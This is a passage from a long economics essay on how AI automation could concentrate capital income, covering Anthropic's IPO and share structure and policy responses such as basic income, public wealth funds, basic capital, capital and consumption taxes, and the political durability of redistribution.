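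A small increase in returns can make large fortunes much more common. In a simplified model, every fortune starts at the same size and grows by 2 percent a year relative to the average income, and each year 4 percent of fortunes collapse and start again. A fortune takes about 115 years to grow tenfold, and about 1 in 100 lasts that long. If growth rises to 3 percent, tenfold growth takes 77 years, and about 1 in 22 fortunes lasts that long.

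Moll, Rachel and Restrepo argue that returns on productive assets rose as automation advanced. Interest rates on government bonds fell for decades over the same period, which seems to contradict the theory, but they reply that safe bonds are the wrong measure. Their mechanism requires only ordinary automation, so owners could grow richer relative to everyone else long before AI can do every job.

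### The argument that inequality will stop correcting itself

Trammell and Patel go much further. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's argument in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless wars, spendthrift heirs or heavy taxes interrupt it. They think this was not true in the past, but that AI will probably make it true in the future.

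They think he was wrong because capital has needed labour. They compare capital to water in a desert where a few people own all the oases. Each owner can earn more by digging another oasis, but once they all do, water is so plentiful that together they earn less than before, and everyone else pays less to drink. The same has happened with machines. If 100 machines each earn $10 a day, their owners get $1,000. If there are 200 machines but not enough people to run them, each might earn only $4, for a total of $800. Wages rise because employers compete for people to run the machines. Most research supports this account. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy.

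Their case for the future has three premises:

1. AI and robots make capital a substitute for labour. If the second hundred machines can run themselves, all 200 might still earn $9 a day, so the owners get $1,800. Capital's share of income rises toward 100 percent.
2. The rich save a larger fraction of their income than other people and earn higher returns on what they save.
3. Nothing then pulls inequality back down, because more capital no longer means lower returns and higher wages.

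They conclude that unless governments redistribute, almost everything will eventually belong to whoever is richest when the change comes, or to their heirs. If everyone owned the same mixture of assets, the Gini coefficient for American income would rise to about 0.75, the level they give for wealth. Because shares are more concentrated than houses, they think about 0.95 is possible even before the rich pull further ahead. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

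None of this requires wages to fall. Trammell and Patel say that people may keep working under full automation, and that their pay may even be very high. As in Restrepo's model, workers could earn as much as they do today while their share of a huge economy became tiny.

### Does the labour share have to reach zero?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income a good deal. He doubts that the share would reach 100 percent, which he thinks could happen in only two ways.

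If machines became perfect substitutes for people, people would have no advantage in any kind of work. Albrecht says this would make labour worthless however much capital there was, but that doesn't follow. Machines can also do every job in Restrepo's model, yet a bookkeeper still earns about what it would cost to replace her. Her share of income vanishes only if robots become extremely cheap or extremely numerous.

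The other way is that workers keep earning something while capital grows without limit. Investors would then have to find it worthwhile to build another machine no matter how many already existed. In Albrecht's calculation, savers want perhaps 3 percent a year for waiting. They also have to be compensated for the machine's loss of value, which is fast for AI hardware because next year's model is better. If that loss is 30 percent a year, the next machine must always be able to earn 33 percent of its price each year. If land, energy or anything else ever pushes the return below that level, accumulation stops and workers keep some share of income. Fast progress in AI therefore makes workers easier to replace, but it also makes the machines that replace them more expensive to own.

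This is a good objection to the assumption that the labour share will go to zero, but the 33 percent is less of an obstacle than it looks. It is a percentage of the machine's price, and machines lose value quickly mostly because equally good new ones keep getting cheaper. Suppose a machine costs $100 today and has to earn $33 a year. If the price falls by a quarter every year, an equally capable machine will cost less than $6 in ten years and have to earn less than $2 a year. Investors can therefore keep adding capacity even as each unit earns less. They would stop only when prices stopped falling, perhaps because energy or materials had become the main cost.

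Albrecht also describes a middle case, in which capital's share settles at 50, 60 or 70 percent, and says the economy would spend a long time there even if it were heading for zero. For most people this matters more than the end point. At a capital share of 70 percent, the invented group needs output to grow 1.8-fold just to keep its income, while a group that lives on capital gets three quarters more than before from the growth in its share alone. So inequality can rise a great deal without either of Albrecht's extreme conditions. What his argument does weaken is the claim that nothing will ever stop it. (He also thinks workers would end up paying much of a tax on capital, which is a separate dispute.)

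### Will the rich keep pulling ahead?

Differences in saving and returns that look small in any one year compound over decades. If a rich family earns 10 percent on its wealth and saves four fifths of that income, its wealth grows by 8 percent a year. If a less wealthy family earns 8 percent and saves half, its wealth grows by 4 percent. If the first family starts out 100 times as rich as the second, it is about 660 times as rich after fifty years. Today the second family can partly make up for this by working, but under full automation it would have only its capital.

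Large fortunes may earn higher returns than small ones. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010, apparently because they could hire better managers and invest in more kinds of assets. Trammell and Patel expect AI to give everyone with the same budget equally good advice. They think access to investments will matter more, since young companies often grow fastest while they are private and only founders, employees and large investors can own them. But they concede that AI could make it easier to value private companies or to pool many people's small savings.

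Their example of a company closed to ordinary savers was xAI, Musk's AI developer, but AI companies don't always stay private. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, which listed its shares in June 2026, and Anthropic followed in November. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Anthropic's offering raised a record $81.3 billion. Up to a fifth of the shares on offer were for small investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*).

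But by then the largest gains had gone to other people. Anthropic's employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, and the offering price was $83. Cameron cites an estimate that 600 early employees now have more than $100 million each. Investors who received shares at the offering price made 17 percent on the first day, while those who bought when trading opened, at $111.50, had lost 13 percent by the close.

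Before the listing, anyone with an index fund already owned a little of Anthropic through Amazon and Google, which own 28 percent of it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Retirement accounts may come to hold its shares directly through such funds (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*). Both routes spread the gains only among people who own shares, which leaves out about two Americans in five.

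Anthropic's founders and employees got their fortunes by working at a start-up for shares, not by inheritance. Many other newly rich people did the same, and this keeps old families from owning everything. Trammell and Patel expect people to stop getting rich this way once AI can found and run companies, because whoever owns the AI would then own the new companies too.

### Income, votes and promises at Anthropic

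Owning part of a company usually brings both a claim on its profits and a say in how it is run. Anthropic separates them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | Yes | One per share |
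| N | Business partners | Yes | None, unless the law requires them |
| F | A company formed by the seven founders | No | 50.1% on most matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | A few limited matters |

The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust's purpose is to balance profit against the company's public mission. The single Class F share gives the founders control of almost all other shareholder decisions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

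Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. Together they own roughly a tenth of Anthropic. If they keep their pledges, they will own about 2 percent and still have 50.1 percent of the vote. They lose that majority only if fewer than three of them remain in the founders' company for 90 days.

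A bookkeeper with Class A shares therefore benefits if Anthropic becomes more valuable, but has practically no influence over what it does. According to the filing, public shareholders' votes will usually make no difference to the result. Mowshowitz titles a section of his commentary "There Will Be No Dividends", so she would have to sell some of her shares each year to live on them. This sort of arrangement hasn't hurt investors so far. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that since 1980, shares in technology companies with more than one class of stock have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. But those investors could sell and buy something else, and most of them had jobs. Votes matter more to people who live on a company's profits, because whoever controls the company decides whether to pay those profits out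 or spend them on more data centres.

At the first day's closing price, the 80 percent of their shares that the founders have pledged is worth about $130 billion. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. Trammell and Patel's forecast assumes that the rich do not become "unprecedentedly philanthropic". That assumption would look weaker if many AI fortunes came with pledges like these. But a pledge to give money away doesn't entitle the bookkeeper, or any other particular person, to receive it, and the donors may reasonably prefer to spend it on malaria.

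Giving wealth to a foundation doesn't necessarily spread it out either. American foundations generally have to spend 5 percent of their assets a year. Trammell and Patel point out that if returns in an automated economy are many times higher than that, a foundation that spends only the minimum will keep growing and own an ever larger share of the economy.

### Would it matter who owned the robots?

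In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson replies that the world Trammell and Patel describe sounds wonderful. He reasons that if robots can do every job, they can do every job for everyone, and people whose material desires are already met don't need to own one. Like the post-scarcity argument, this leaves out a necessary premise, that the owners would use their robots to meet other people's needs. Robots that could build the bookkeeper a house might build data centres for their owner instead, and she has nothing to offer that would change the owner's mind. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies more bluntly to another critic that anyone without enough capital starves even as prices fall and quality rises.

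Thompson also doubts that today's property laws would survive. He finds it odd to imagine AI with such abilities still under human control and subject to the rules of 2025, and expects ideas about property to change considerably if abundance arrives. Hume would have agreed that property loses its point when there is plenty of everything. Mowshowitz lists several things Trammell and Patel take for granted, including that people rather than AIs will still own most capital and that courts would respect a claim to something as large as a galaxy.

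These are serious doubts about any forecast for the next century, but they don't help a person without capital. She gains if voters change the rules to share the machines, but that is redistribution, which Trammell and Patel also want. If AIs or a small group of people stop respecting the rules, any shares she has become worthless along with everyone else's. So the weaker property rights are likely to be, the less she can rely on ownership for income.

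Thompson also argues that people will still want and pay for things from other people, such as art, company and conversation. Imas holds a similar view. Such spending would keep the labour share above zero. If people spent a tenth of their income on human work, the invented group would need output to grow 3.9-fold instead of 9.4-fold. But this assumes that the group keeps its 30 percent of all pay, and Thompson's favourite example is podcasting, where one person can reach millions of listeners and a few people are paid extremely well. If the group's share of pay fell to 10 percent, it would need output to grow 6.7-fold. Nursing and teaching would spread the money more widely, since a nurse can look after only so many patients.

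Thompson suspects that Trammell and Patel's real worry is envy, since people judge what they have by what others have. Mowshowitz doesn't mind other people owning galaxies if he can live in comfort and safety. He thinks the better reason to fear great inequality is that wealth turns into political power. Envy is a poor reason to reject a world in which everyone is rich, but a person who lives on what the owners of the machines choose to give her, or on taxes they could vote away, has another reason to care how much richer they are.

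### What a large enough stake would look like

If the labour share fell to zero, the hypothetical group would need to own 18.8 percent of capital to keep its present share of income. To keep its present level of income, it would need only 6.3 percent if output tripled, and its existing 2 percent would be enough if output grew 9.4-fold. For everyone to live decently, everyone has to own some capital, but ownership can remain far from equal.

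Keeping the profits within the country isn't enough. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) compares two sets of assumptions about automation. In the bad case, automation displaces many low-skilled workers, makes older equipment obsolete and pays most of its profits to owners outside the country's households, and consumption is lower than it would be without automation. In the good case, it raises productivity more, does less damage and pays more of its profits to households, and consumption rises. A rough comparison with current data in the paper puts the United States near the boundary between the two. The cases differ in several ways, so comparing them doesn't show how much ownership matters by itself. Households in the model also receive automation's profits in proportion to their wealth, so those without wealth get none.

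The stake would also have to cover much more than the AI companies. Anthropic's value briefly passed $2 trillion on its first day of trading. Divided equally among about 340 million Americans, that is a one-time sum of less than $6,000 each. Trammell and Patel note that most of the profits from a new technology have usually gone to the owners of things that become more useful alongside it. A broad fund that owns part of every large company is therefore a safer holding for a bookkeeper than shares in this year's leading AI developer.

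People who live only on capital would also need protection against losing it. A worker who spends her savings on a hospital bill can earn the money again, but they can't. Trammell and Patel suggest that the state might have to limit how fast people can spend their assets, so that they and their children don't end up with nothing. That would protect owners from bad decisions and fraud, but it would also lock up their money when they may need it most.

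She could try to save up for a stake. If she earns $48,000 a year and saves a tenth of it at a return of 5 percent, after twenty years she has about $159,000, which pays her about $7,900 a year. If AI takes her job after five years, she has about $26,500, which pays about $1,300 a year. At a return of 20 percent, the twenty-year savings would pay nearly $32,000 a year, although the price of shares she already owned might fall as interest rates rose. But she can save only while she has a wage, and many low-paid workers can't save a tenth of their pay. Most people who own nothing now would have to get their stake from somebody else.

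## Taxes, dividends and public ownership

The state is the most likely source of that stake, because it can collect from unwilling owners. It also has to decide what form the stake should take. If AI replaces the bookkeeper, a government could tax the profits and send her money, buy shares in the companies and pay her from the returns, or give her shares of her own.

### Who controls the capital

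Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, arrange the main proposals by how much control they give citizens over capital. A universal basic income gives the least, because private owners keep all the capital and citizens influence them only by electing politicians who can tax and regulate. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state is also a shareholder, so it can vote at company meetings and still receives dividends if a company moves abroad to escape its taxes. Universal basic capital goes further by giving each person income-producing assets, so that people collect the dividends and cast the votes themselves.

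A government could provide universal basic services, meaning everything people need, free of charge, without changing who owns the machines.

| Scheme | What people get | Who holds the assets | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Cash | Private owners | Marshall Islands |
| Basic services | Housing, food, care | Private owners, apart from the services | Nordic welfare states |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Cash or services | The state | Alaska, Norway |
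| Basic capital | Shares or other assets | Each citizen | American accounts for newborns |

Trammell and Ho accept that control is more complicated than a single scale can show. A democratic state that used its shareholder votes aggressively might give citizens more say over companies than they would have as millions of scattered small shareholders. Shares can also carry votes that make no difference, as Anthropic's Class A shares do.

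Trammell and Ho offer several reasons to give people capital rather than cash they could use to buy it. People who have always lived on wages might save too little. Wide ownership might protect everybody from a few very powerful owners, but people buying shares for themselves wouldn't take that benefit to others into account. A large fund can also make investments that are closed to small savers. However, cash would let the bookkeeper pay for something she may need this month, such as a car repair.

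### A dividend from the extreme scenario

A basic income of $1,000 a month for each of 340 million Americans would have a gross cost of about $4.1 trillion a year.

In the extreme scenario for 2030, American output is about $44.4 trillion, and owners of capital receive 54.8 percent of it, or $24.3 trillion. Without AI, output would be about $33.5 trillion and owners would receive 40 percent, or $13.4 trillion. AI therefore raises capital income by about $10.9 trillion. A 30 percent tax on that increase would raise about $3.3 trillion, enough to pay everyone about $9,600 a year.

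A typical full-time American worker earns a little over $60,000, so the dividend would replace less than a sixth of that wage. Someone living alone with no other income would be far below the official poverty line of about $16,000. A family of four would get about $38,500, somewhat above its poverty line.

Even $9,600 is too high, because part of the $10.9 trillion only replaces equipment that has worn out or become obsolete. Depreciation is now about a sixth of American output, or roughly two fifths of what capital earns. If it were also two fifths of the new income, and only the rest were taxed, the dividend would be about $5,800. If owners then avoided a fifth of the tax, it would be about $4,600. A real tax would also have to fall on all capital income, because a tax office cannot observe what capital would have earned without AI. Raising the full $3.3 trillion from all $24.3 trillion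 would mean increasing the tax rate by 13.5 percentage points.

The $9,600 dividend, which costs 7.4 percent of output, is far below Musk's "universal high income". Trammell and Ho suggest that the name would suit a basic income set at a fixed percentage of output if output grew explosively. At 7.4 percent, the economy would have to be five times as large to give everyone $48,000. That would take about eleven years at the scenario's growth rate of 15.4 percent, and about 81 years at 2 percent. A higher percentage would reach $48,000 sooner, but paying everyone that much in 2030 would take two thirds of all capital income, before depreciation.

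A government can give each person much more if it pays fewer people. In the extreme scenario, about 20 million people are unemployed, and giving each of them $48,000 would cost less than $1 trillion. But a payment limited to the unemployed would give nothing to an accountant who kept her job at much lower pay.

A negative income tax pays a guaranteed amount to people with no income and reduces it gradually as they earn. With a guarantee of $20,000 and a reduction of 40 cents for each dollar earned, a person with no earnings gets $20,000, one who earns $25,000 gets $10,000, and the payment ends at $50,000. A basic income of $20,000 combined with a 40 percent tax on earnings would leave each of these people with the same total income as the negative income tax does. The gross cost of a basic income therefore overstates how much it redistributes, since many people would pay their basic income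 back in tax.

National schemes are rare. In late 2010 Iran cut its subsidies for fuel and bread and began paying cash to nearly everyone instead. The payments started at more than a quarter of the median household's income, but the government left the amount unchanged and inflation eroded most of its value. According to Das (2026), no country has a full basic income, though the Marshall Islands has paid every citizen about $200 a quarter from a trust fund since November 2025.

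### Paying in services

Iran's experience suggests that public services have an advantage over cash payments, because services keep their value when prices rise. If Baumol's cost disease made nursing more expensive, people entitled to a nurse would still get one, though the state would pay more. Public housing has a similar advantage. Landlords can capture much of a cash payment by raising rents, whereas a city that builds flats and rents them out adds to the housing supply.

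Trammell and Ho describe universal basic services as a Nordic welfare state that also covers food and housing. In 2017 researchers at University College London estimated that Britain could add housing, food, local transport and internet access to its free services for about 2.3 percent of national output. The figure was low because they planned free meals and new homes only for a minority in need, and feeding and housing everybody would cost many times more.

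AI could make some services very cheap to provide, especially teaching and diagnosis. The state would still have to ration scarce ones such as housing, usually with a waiting list, and a family may not want the flat it is offered. If the state gave cash instead, the family could decide which home to spend it on.

### Public funds in Alaska and Norway

Alaska has paid residents an annual dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue. The fund is worth more than $80 billion, or over $100,000 for each Alaskan, but the dividend was only $1,000 in 2025. The legislature decides each year how to divide the money drawn from the fund, and it spent more than four fifths of the 2025 draw on the state budget.

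Norway's fund, which also comes from oil and gas, was worth about $2 trillion at the end of 2025, or some $360,000 per Norwegian. It pays no dividends to individuals. Instead, the government aims to spend about 3 percent of the fund's value in a normal year through the ordinary budget. That comes to about $10,700 per person, a little more than the dividend from the extreme scenario. Trammell and Ho think Norway's arrangement is closer to universal basic services, because the money pays for hospitals and schools.

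The United States would find it hard to copy Norway quickly. Paying everyone $9,600 a year by spending 3 percent of a fund annually would take a fund of $109 trillion, more than all the shares listed on American exchanges were worth at the end of 2025. The government could build up a stake by requiring companies to issue it new shares each year. If it received 1 percent of every company annually, it would own about 18 percent after twenty years.

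Oil was also unusually easy to share. The deposits lay under public land or seabed, and nobody could move them to another country. Norway taxes petroleum profits at 78 percent, and oil companies still drill there. A data centre is harder to tax at that rate because its owner could have built it elsewhere.

### Shares of one's own

Universal basic capital so far exists only in small amounts. Under a 2025 law, the US government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At a return of 5 percent above inflation, that grows to about $2,400 by age 18 and could then pay $120 a year.

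An account that paid $9,600 a year at the same return would need to hold $192,000. To give every newborn that much by eighteen, the government would have to deposit about $80,000 at birth, or roughly $290 billion a year for 3.6 million births. Compounding keeps the cost below 1 percent of current American output, which makes basic capital look affordable. But the bookkeeper would get nothing, and children born this year will not turn eighteen until 2044.

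Anthropic (2026), in an economic policy framework published in June, proposes making the accounts permanent and extending them to young adults, to workers in occupations that AI threatens, and eventually to all working-age adults. Shares in AI companies could help fund them. Anthropic concedes that accounts like these grow too slowly to make up for near-term permanent job losses. It also proposes letting people withdraw money for retraining or moving. That would help someone between jobs, but it conflicts with the aim of basic capital, since a person who has sold her shares to pay for a course can't live on their dividends.

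### Taxes that don't depend on wages

All these schemes need money, and governments now raise much of theirs by taxing wages. Anthropic's framework, citing the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, notes that effective tax rates are much higher on labour than on capital. As income shifts from labour to capital, tax revenue therefore falls as a share of the economy, even as the economy grows.

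Suppose a country taxes labour income at 30 percent and capital income at 15 percent. If output is 100 and the labour share is 60 percent, the state collects 24. In the extreme scenario, output is 132.4 and the state collects 28.8, or about 22 percent of output. If owners hired nobody and output were 300, the state would collect 45, or 15 percent. Revenue rises even as its share of output falls, which helps the optimists' case, but whether it rises enough depends on how many people have lost their wages and need support.

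Growth might also improve public finances less than it seems to. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, consider a case in which AI adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth and everyone's income rises in proportion. After thirty years, American output is 16 percent higher than it would have been without AI, and the federal debt is lower by 39 percent of output. Extra tax revenue accounts for only 2 of those 39 points. About 30 come from public spending growing more slowly than the economy, including pensions that rise with prices while workers' incomes rise faster. If voters want pensioners and public services to share in the growth, most of the saving disappears. This weakens Khosla's argument that a country growing at 5 percent could easily afford to support people.

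Anthropic lists higher taxes on capital gains, taxes on consumption, and levies on AI use, measured in tokens, computing or revenue, as possible sources of new revenue. A levy on AI developers is popular because its link to the harm is obvious, but it would raise little at present. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $67 billion a year, and 30 percent of that would pay each American about $59. Most of the extra capital income in the extreme scenario would have to come from elsewhere, including chip makers, cloud companies and the many firms that save money by using AI. A token tax would reach those users, but it would make AI more expensive, which works against lower prices. It would also tax a nurse who uses AI to write up her notes at the same rate as a firm that uses it to replace her.

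Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to become more important as wages shrink. A tax on spending reaches people who live on dividends, and it doesn't tax the money that owners invest in new machines. It also takes money from the poor, but a basic income can more than repay them. With a 20 percent sales tax, someone who spends $10,000 before tax pays $2,000 and could receive a basic income of $9,600. The tax is less effective on very rich people, because they spend only a small part of what they earn. And if AI systems eventually run much of the economy and use most of its output to expand themselves, a tax on what people consume will miss most of that output. Governments would then need to tax the systems or their owners directly.

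### Who pays a tax on capital

The person who pays a tax can pass some of the burden on to others, and economists call the final division of that burden the tax's incidence. Albrecht argues that workers bear much of a tax on capital as long as labour still matters.

Suppose investors want to keep at least $5 a year for every $100 they put into machines, and would otherwise spend the money. Without a tax, they build until the next $100 machine would earn less than $5 a year. With a 30 percent tax, a machine has to earn $7.14 for its owner to keep $5, so nobody builds the ones that would earn $6. Workers then have less equipment, so they produce less and earn less, while the owners still keep $5 on each $100.

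The tax eventually lowers wages by 21 percent if machines never wear out, the labour share is 60 percent and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is one. In an economy that used to produce 100, workers lose about 12.7 and the state collects about 9.5, because output has fallen too, so workers as a group would be worse off even if the state gave them all the revenue. Albrecht adds that the loss grows when machines replace people easily, since firms then cut back more sharply on machines that have become expensive. The tax would therefore lower wages most under the conditions that would make AI owners rich.

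This argument is strong, but it applies to workers as a group and over the long run. The bookkeeper has no wage left to lose, so she gains from the payment, partly at the expense of electricians who still have jobs. Owners also cannot reverse their investment in a data centre once it is built, so they bear more of the tax in its early years.

Some capital income is also much higher than is needed to attract investment. Many of Anthropic's early employees, for example, would surely have taken the job for a fraction of what their share options turned out to be worth. A government can target such gains by taxing profits but letting companies deduct the full cost of an investment immediately. With a 30 percent tax, a $100 machine costs its owner $70 after the deduction. If it earns $5, the owner keeps $3.50, which is 5 percent of $70, the same return as without the tax. Ordinary investments remain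 worth making, and the state takes 30 percent of the exceptional profits.

Trammell and Patel call a progressive global tax on capital "essentially the only way to prevent inequality from growing extreme." They mean at a later stage, when machines do nearly everything and there is hardly any wage income for a tax to reduce. The main drawback of the tax would then be slower growth. If owners earn 10 percent a year and reinvest all of it, their capital grows almost elevenfold in 25 years. If a 30 percent tax on those earnings goes to people's living costs, it grows a little more than fivefold. Someone who owns nothing is still much better off with the tax, because without it they would get no share of the economy.

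They want the tax to be global because a factory without workers can go anywhere. Albrecht replies that an agreement between countries would stop capital from moving but not people from saving less. He also cites the economist Basil Halperin's point that governments could still tax consumption or land, which makes "the only way" too strong.

Albrecht is more persuasive about the next decade or so. Even in the extreme scenario, wages make up 45 percent of income in 2030, and a heavy tax on all capital could reduce them substantially. Taxes on land, consumption and exceptional profits are safer at that stage. Trammell and Patel are more persuasive about an economy in which wages have almost vanished. Governments would find it hard to know when to switch, and by then capital owners may have enough power to stop them.

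### What AI companies and their leaders propose

In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Google DeepMind economists Jacobs and Imas (2026) assess eleven policies by four criteria: whether each would strengthen people's agency and democracy, protect welfare, hold up across different economic futures, and be feasible for governments to carry out. The essay appears on the DeepMind Institute, a platform whose pieces give their authors' views, not Google's official position (Constantin 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

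The criteria can conflict. For example, basic capital gives people more control than a monthly payment but takes much longer to set up. A technical paper from Google DeepMind with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI*, covers 24 policies and recommends a gradual strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by industrial policy. That is sensible under uncertainty, since the tax pays out little if most people keep their incomes and more if many lose them. The paper's ranking is weaker evidence, because it relies on an automated evaluation by multiple agents, whose assessments may differ from how the policies would work.

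Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, includes tax among five policy areas that AI will force governments to rethink. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, quotes Amodei's view that a large and permanent fall in the demand for labour would probably require long-term income support. That support could include a basic income financed by "taxes on relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax."

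Anthropic's more cautious framework recommends capital accounts and wage insurance now, longer unemployment benefits if unemployment reaches about 10 percent, and new forms of redistribution if it exceeds historical peaks. Anthropic names basic income and sovereign wealth funds as candidates for that redistribution but endorses neither. It says it is willing to pay its fair share but doesn't specify an amount.

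Unemployment may be a poor guide to when the last stage has arrived. In the extreme scenario it is 11.9 percent, below the peaks of 1933 and 2020, so the main response under the framework would be temporary help. By then, though, practically all of the gain in output has gone to the owners of capital. Anthropic says governments should also watch wages and the labour share, which would give a better warning in this case.

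Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has shifted his support from cash payments towards shared ownership. In 2021 he proposed taxing large companies 2.5 percent of their market value each year, payable in shares, taxing land at the same rate, and distributing the proceeds to every adult. Knight reports that in May 2026 Altman told *The Atlantic* that fixed cash payments alone would not be enough. He now favours public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", which would give each person a share of AI computing capacity to use, sell or give away. Compute is a risky source of income because chips lose value quickly and a glut could reduce the income from them to nothing, as in Garicano's model.

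The former US labour secretary Robert Reich, whom Knight also quotes, mentions a fund that would own half of all AI shares. At a valuation of $2 trillion, half of Anthropic would be worth $1 trillion, and spending 3 percent of that each year would give every American about $88 a year.

According to Brookings, a Washington research institute, US proposals in mid-2026 included token taxes, public wealth funds and broad share ownership. Elected officials or candidates backed some of these proposals, but none had become federal law by then. The US government did buy about a tenth of the chip maker Intel in 2025, though the purchase gave citizens no right to a dividend.

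## Who can make the sharing last, and who is left outside it

A parliament can end a dividend it voted for. Iran let inflation shrink its cash payments, and Alaska's legislature decides every year how much of the oil fund's money residents will get. If the bookkeeper lives another forty years without a wage, ten or more successive governments will have to keep paying her. Some will face a war or a debt crisis, and all will hear from owners of capital who want lower taxes.

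### What governments need from people

Pessimists about this start by asking why governments look after their people at all. A common version of their argument, which Trammell and Ho also describe, goes roughly like this:

1. Governments and employers have needed ordinary people to work, pay taxes and serve in armies.
2. People could demand things in return, because they could strike, refuse to fight or leave.
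3. In industrial countries, this helped them win the vote, public schools and the welfare state.
4. AI and robots take over the work and the fighting, and taxes on their owners replace taxes on wages.
5. People then have little that a government needs, so it can stop supporting them at little cost to itself.

The historical evidence for the third step is fairly good. Trammell and Ho note that industry brought workers together in cities and made it worth teaching them to read, and both changes made strikes easier to organise. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) add in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that factory owners supported public education because they needed skilled workers. The same owners resisted unions, labour laws and social insurance, which most rich countries introduced only towards 1900 or later.

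Train drivers can stop the trains today by striking, but if software drives the trains, the former drivers can protest and the trains will keep running. Rebellion may also get harder. Trammell and Patel mention the worry that a state with obedient military robots could put down a revolt without any popular support. A government that wanted to be generous might also fear falling behind a rival that spent the money on data centres.

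Laws, habits and moral beliefs can keep a welfare state going long after some of the original reasons for it have gone, so payments would not necessarily stop as soon as the last job disappeared. But the pessimists claim that once the jobs were gone, nothing else would keep it going.

### The comparison with oil states

Some writers call this danger the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, which is the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to grow slowly and be badly governed. A ruler who gets his income from oil or minerals doesn't need educated workers or prosperous taxpayers. AI could give governments a similar source of income that wouldn't run out as oil does, so they would have less reason than the rulers of oil-rich countries to prepare for needing their people again.

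Oil doesn't always lead to neglect. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. An autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea it fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers with oil money build welfare states when they fear a revolt, and Oman's sultan came to power during one. Oman therefore fits the bargaining argument, because its people could threaten their ruler.

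Norway is the usual counterexample. When it found oil in 1969, it had been an independent democracy since 1905, with a capable civil service and a free press. The economists Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that already had fairly strong democracies did not. That is encouraging for countries that are already solid democracies when AI arrives, but only about 13 percent of the world's people live in a liberal democracy.

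Norway is also an easier case than the one the pessimists have in mind. Oil provides about 30 percent of its government's revenue, and Norwegians still do the country's work and pay much of the rest in taxes. They never lost their bargaining power, so their experience is weak evidence about a democracy in which most people have no power except their votes.

### Supporting people who don't work

Trammell and Ho think the pessimistic argument may be too fatalistic. Rich countries already pay large sums to people whose labour employers don't value highly, such as the disabled, the destitute and especially the old, and in principle this could continue indefinitely. If one rich person cheats on his taxes, the others still fund the legal system that makes him pay, partly because it would do the same to them if they cheated. The owners of machines could make one another pay taxes in this way even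 if nobody else had any economic power.

Pensions are weak evidence that democracies will support people who have no labour to withhold, because most pensioners used to work, most workers expect to become pensioners, and old people vote in large numbers. People with severe disabilities from birth are a better test. They have never had labour to withhold, and rich democracies do support them, though often meagrely. But workers help pay for that support, and they still have bargaining power of their own. After AGI, nearly everyone would depend on the payments, which would make them far more expensive but also give far more voters a reason to defend them.

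*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, predicts that those voters will use their numbers to vote for redistribution. People who oppose a wealth tax today, when the economy needs investors and founders, may feel less generous towards rich people who no longer contribute anything. Trammell and Patel agree that redistribution should get easier as long as democracy lasts. Governments would no longer have to let people keep large incomes to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages.

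This is a good reply to anyone who thinks voters would accept poverty in the middle of plenty, but it doesn't address the worry that elections might stop deciding who controls the state. The Astral Codex Ten essay suggests a practical safeguard in which governments check whether developers instruct their AI to obey the company or the government when the two conflict. That would help voters only while the government still answered to them.

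### A switch for every citizen

Besides votes, people might need leverage that the powerful can't ignore. Trammell and Ho imagine that every citizen owns valuable equipment, such as a rack of servers, and has a device that can redirect it, shut it down or even destroy it. If the government cancelled the bookkeeper's dividend, she and millions of others could switch off their machines, much as workers now go on strike.

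Trammell and Ho admit that these "kill switches" may sound "cartoonish", and that a badly designed scheme would carry immense risks. For example, a hacker or a small group of angry citizens might black out a hospital. They raise the idea mainly to show how far control over capital could extend beyond owning shares. Trammell and Patel make the related point that power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to make them.

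New machines would need the switches too. If the stock of machines grew by 15 percent a year and the new ones had no switches, people could turn off only half of it after five years and about a quarter after ten. Somebody would have to make owners keep installing switches, which requires the kind of power over owners that the switches are supposed to provide.

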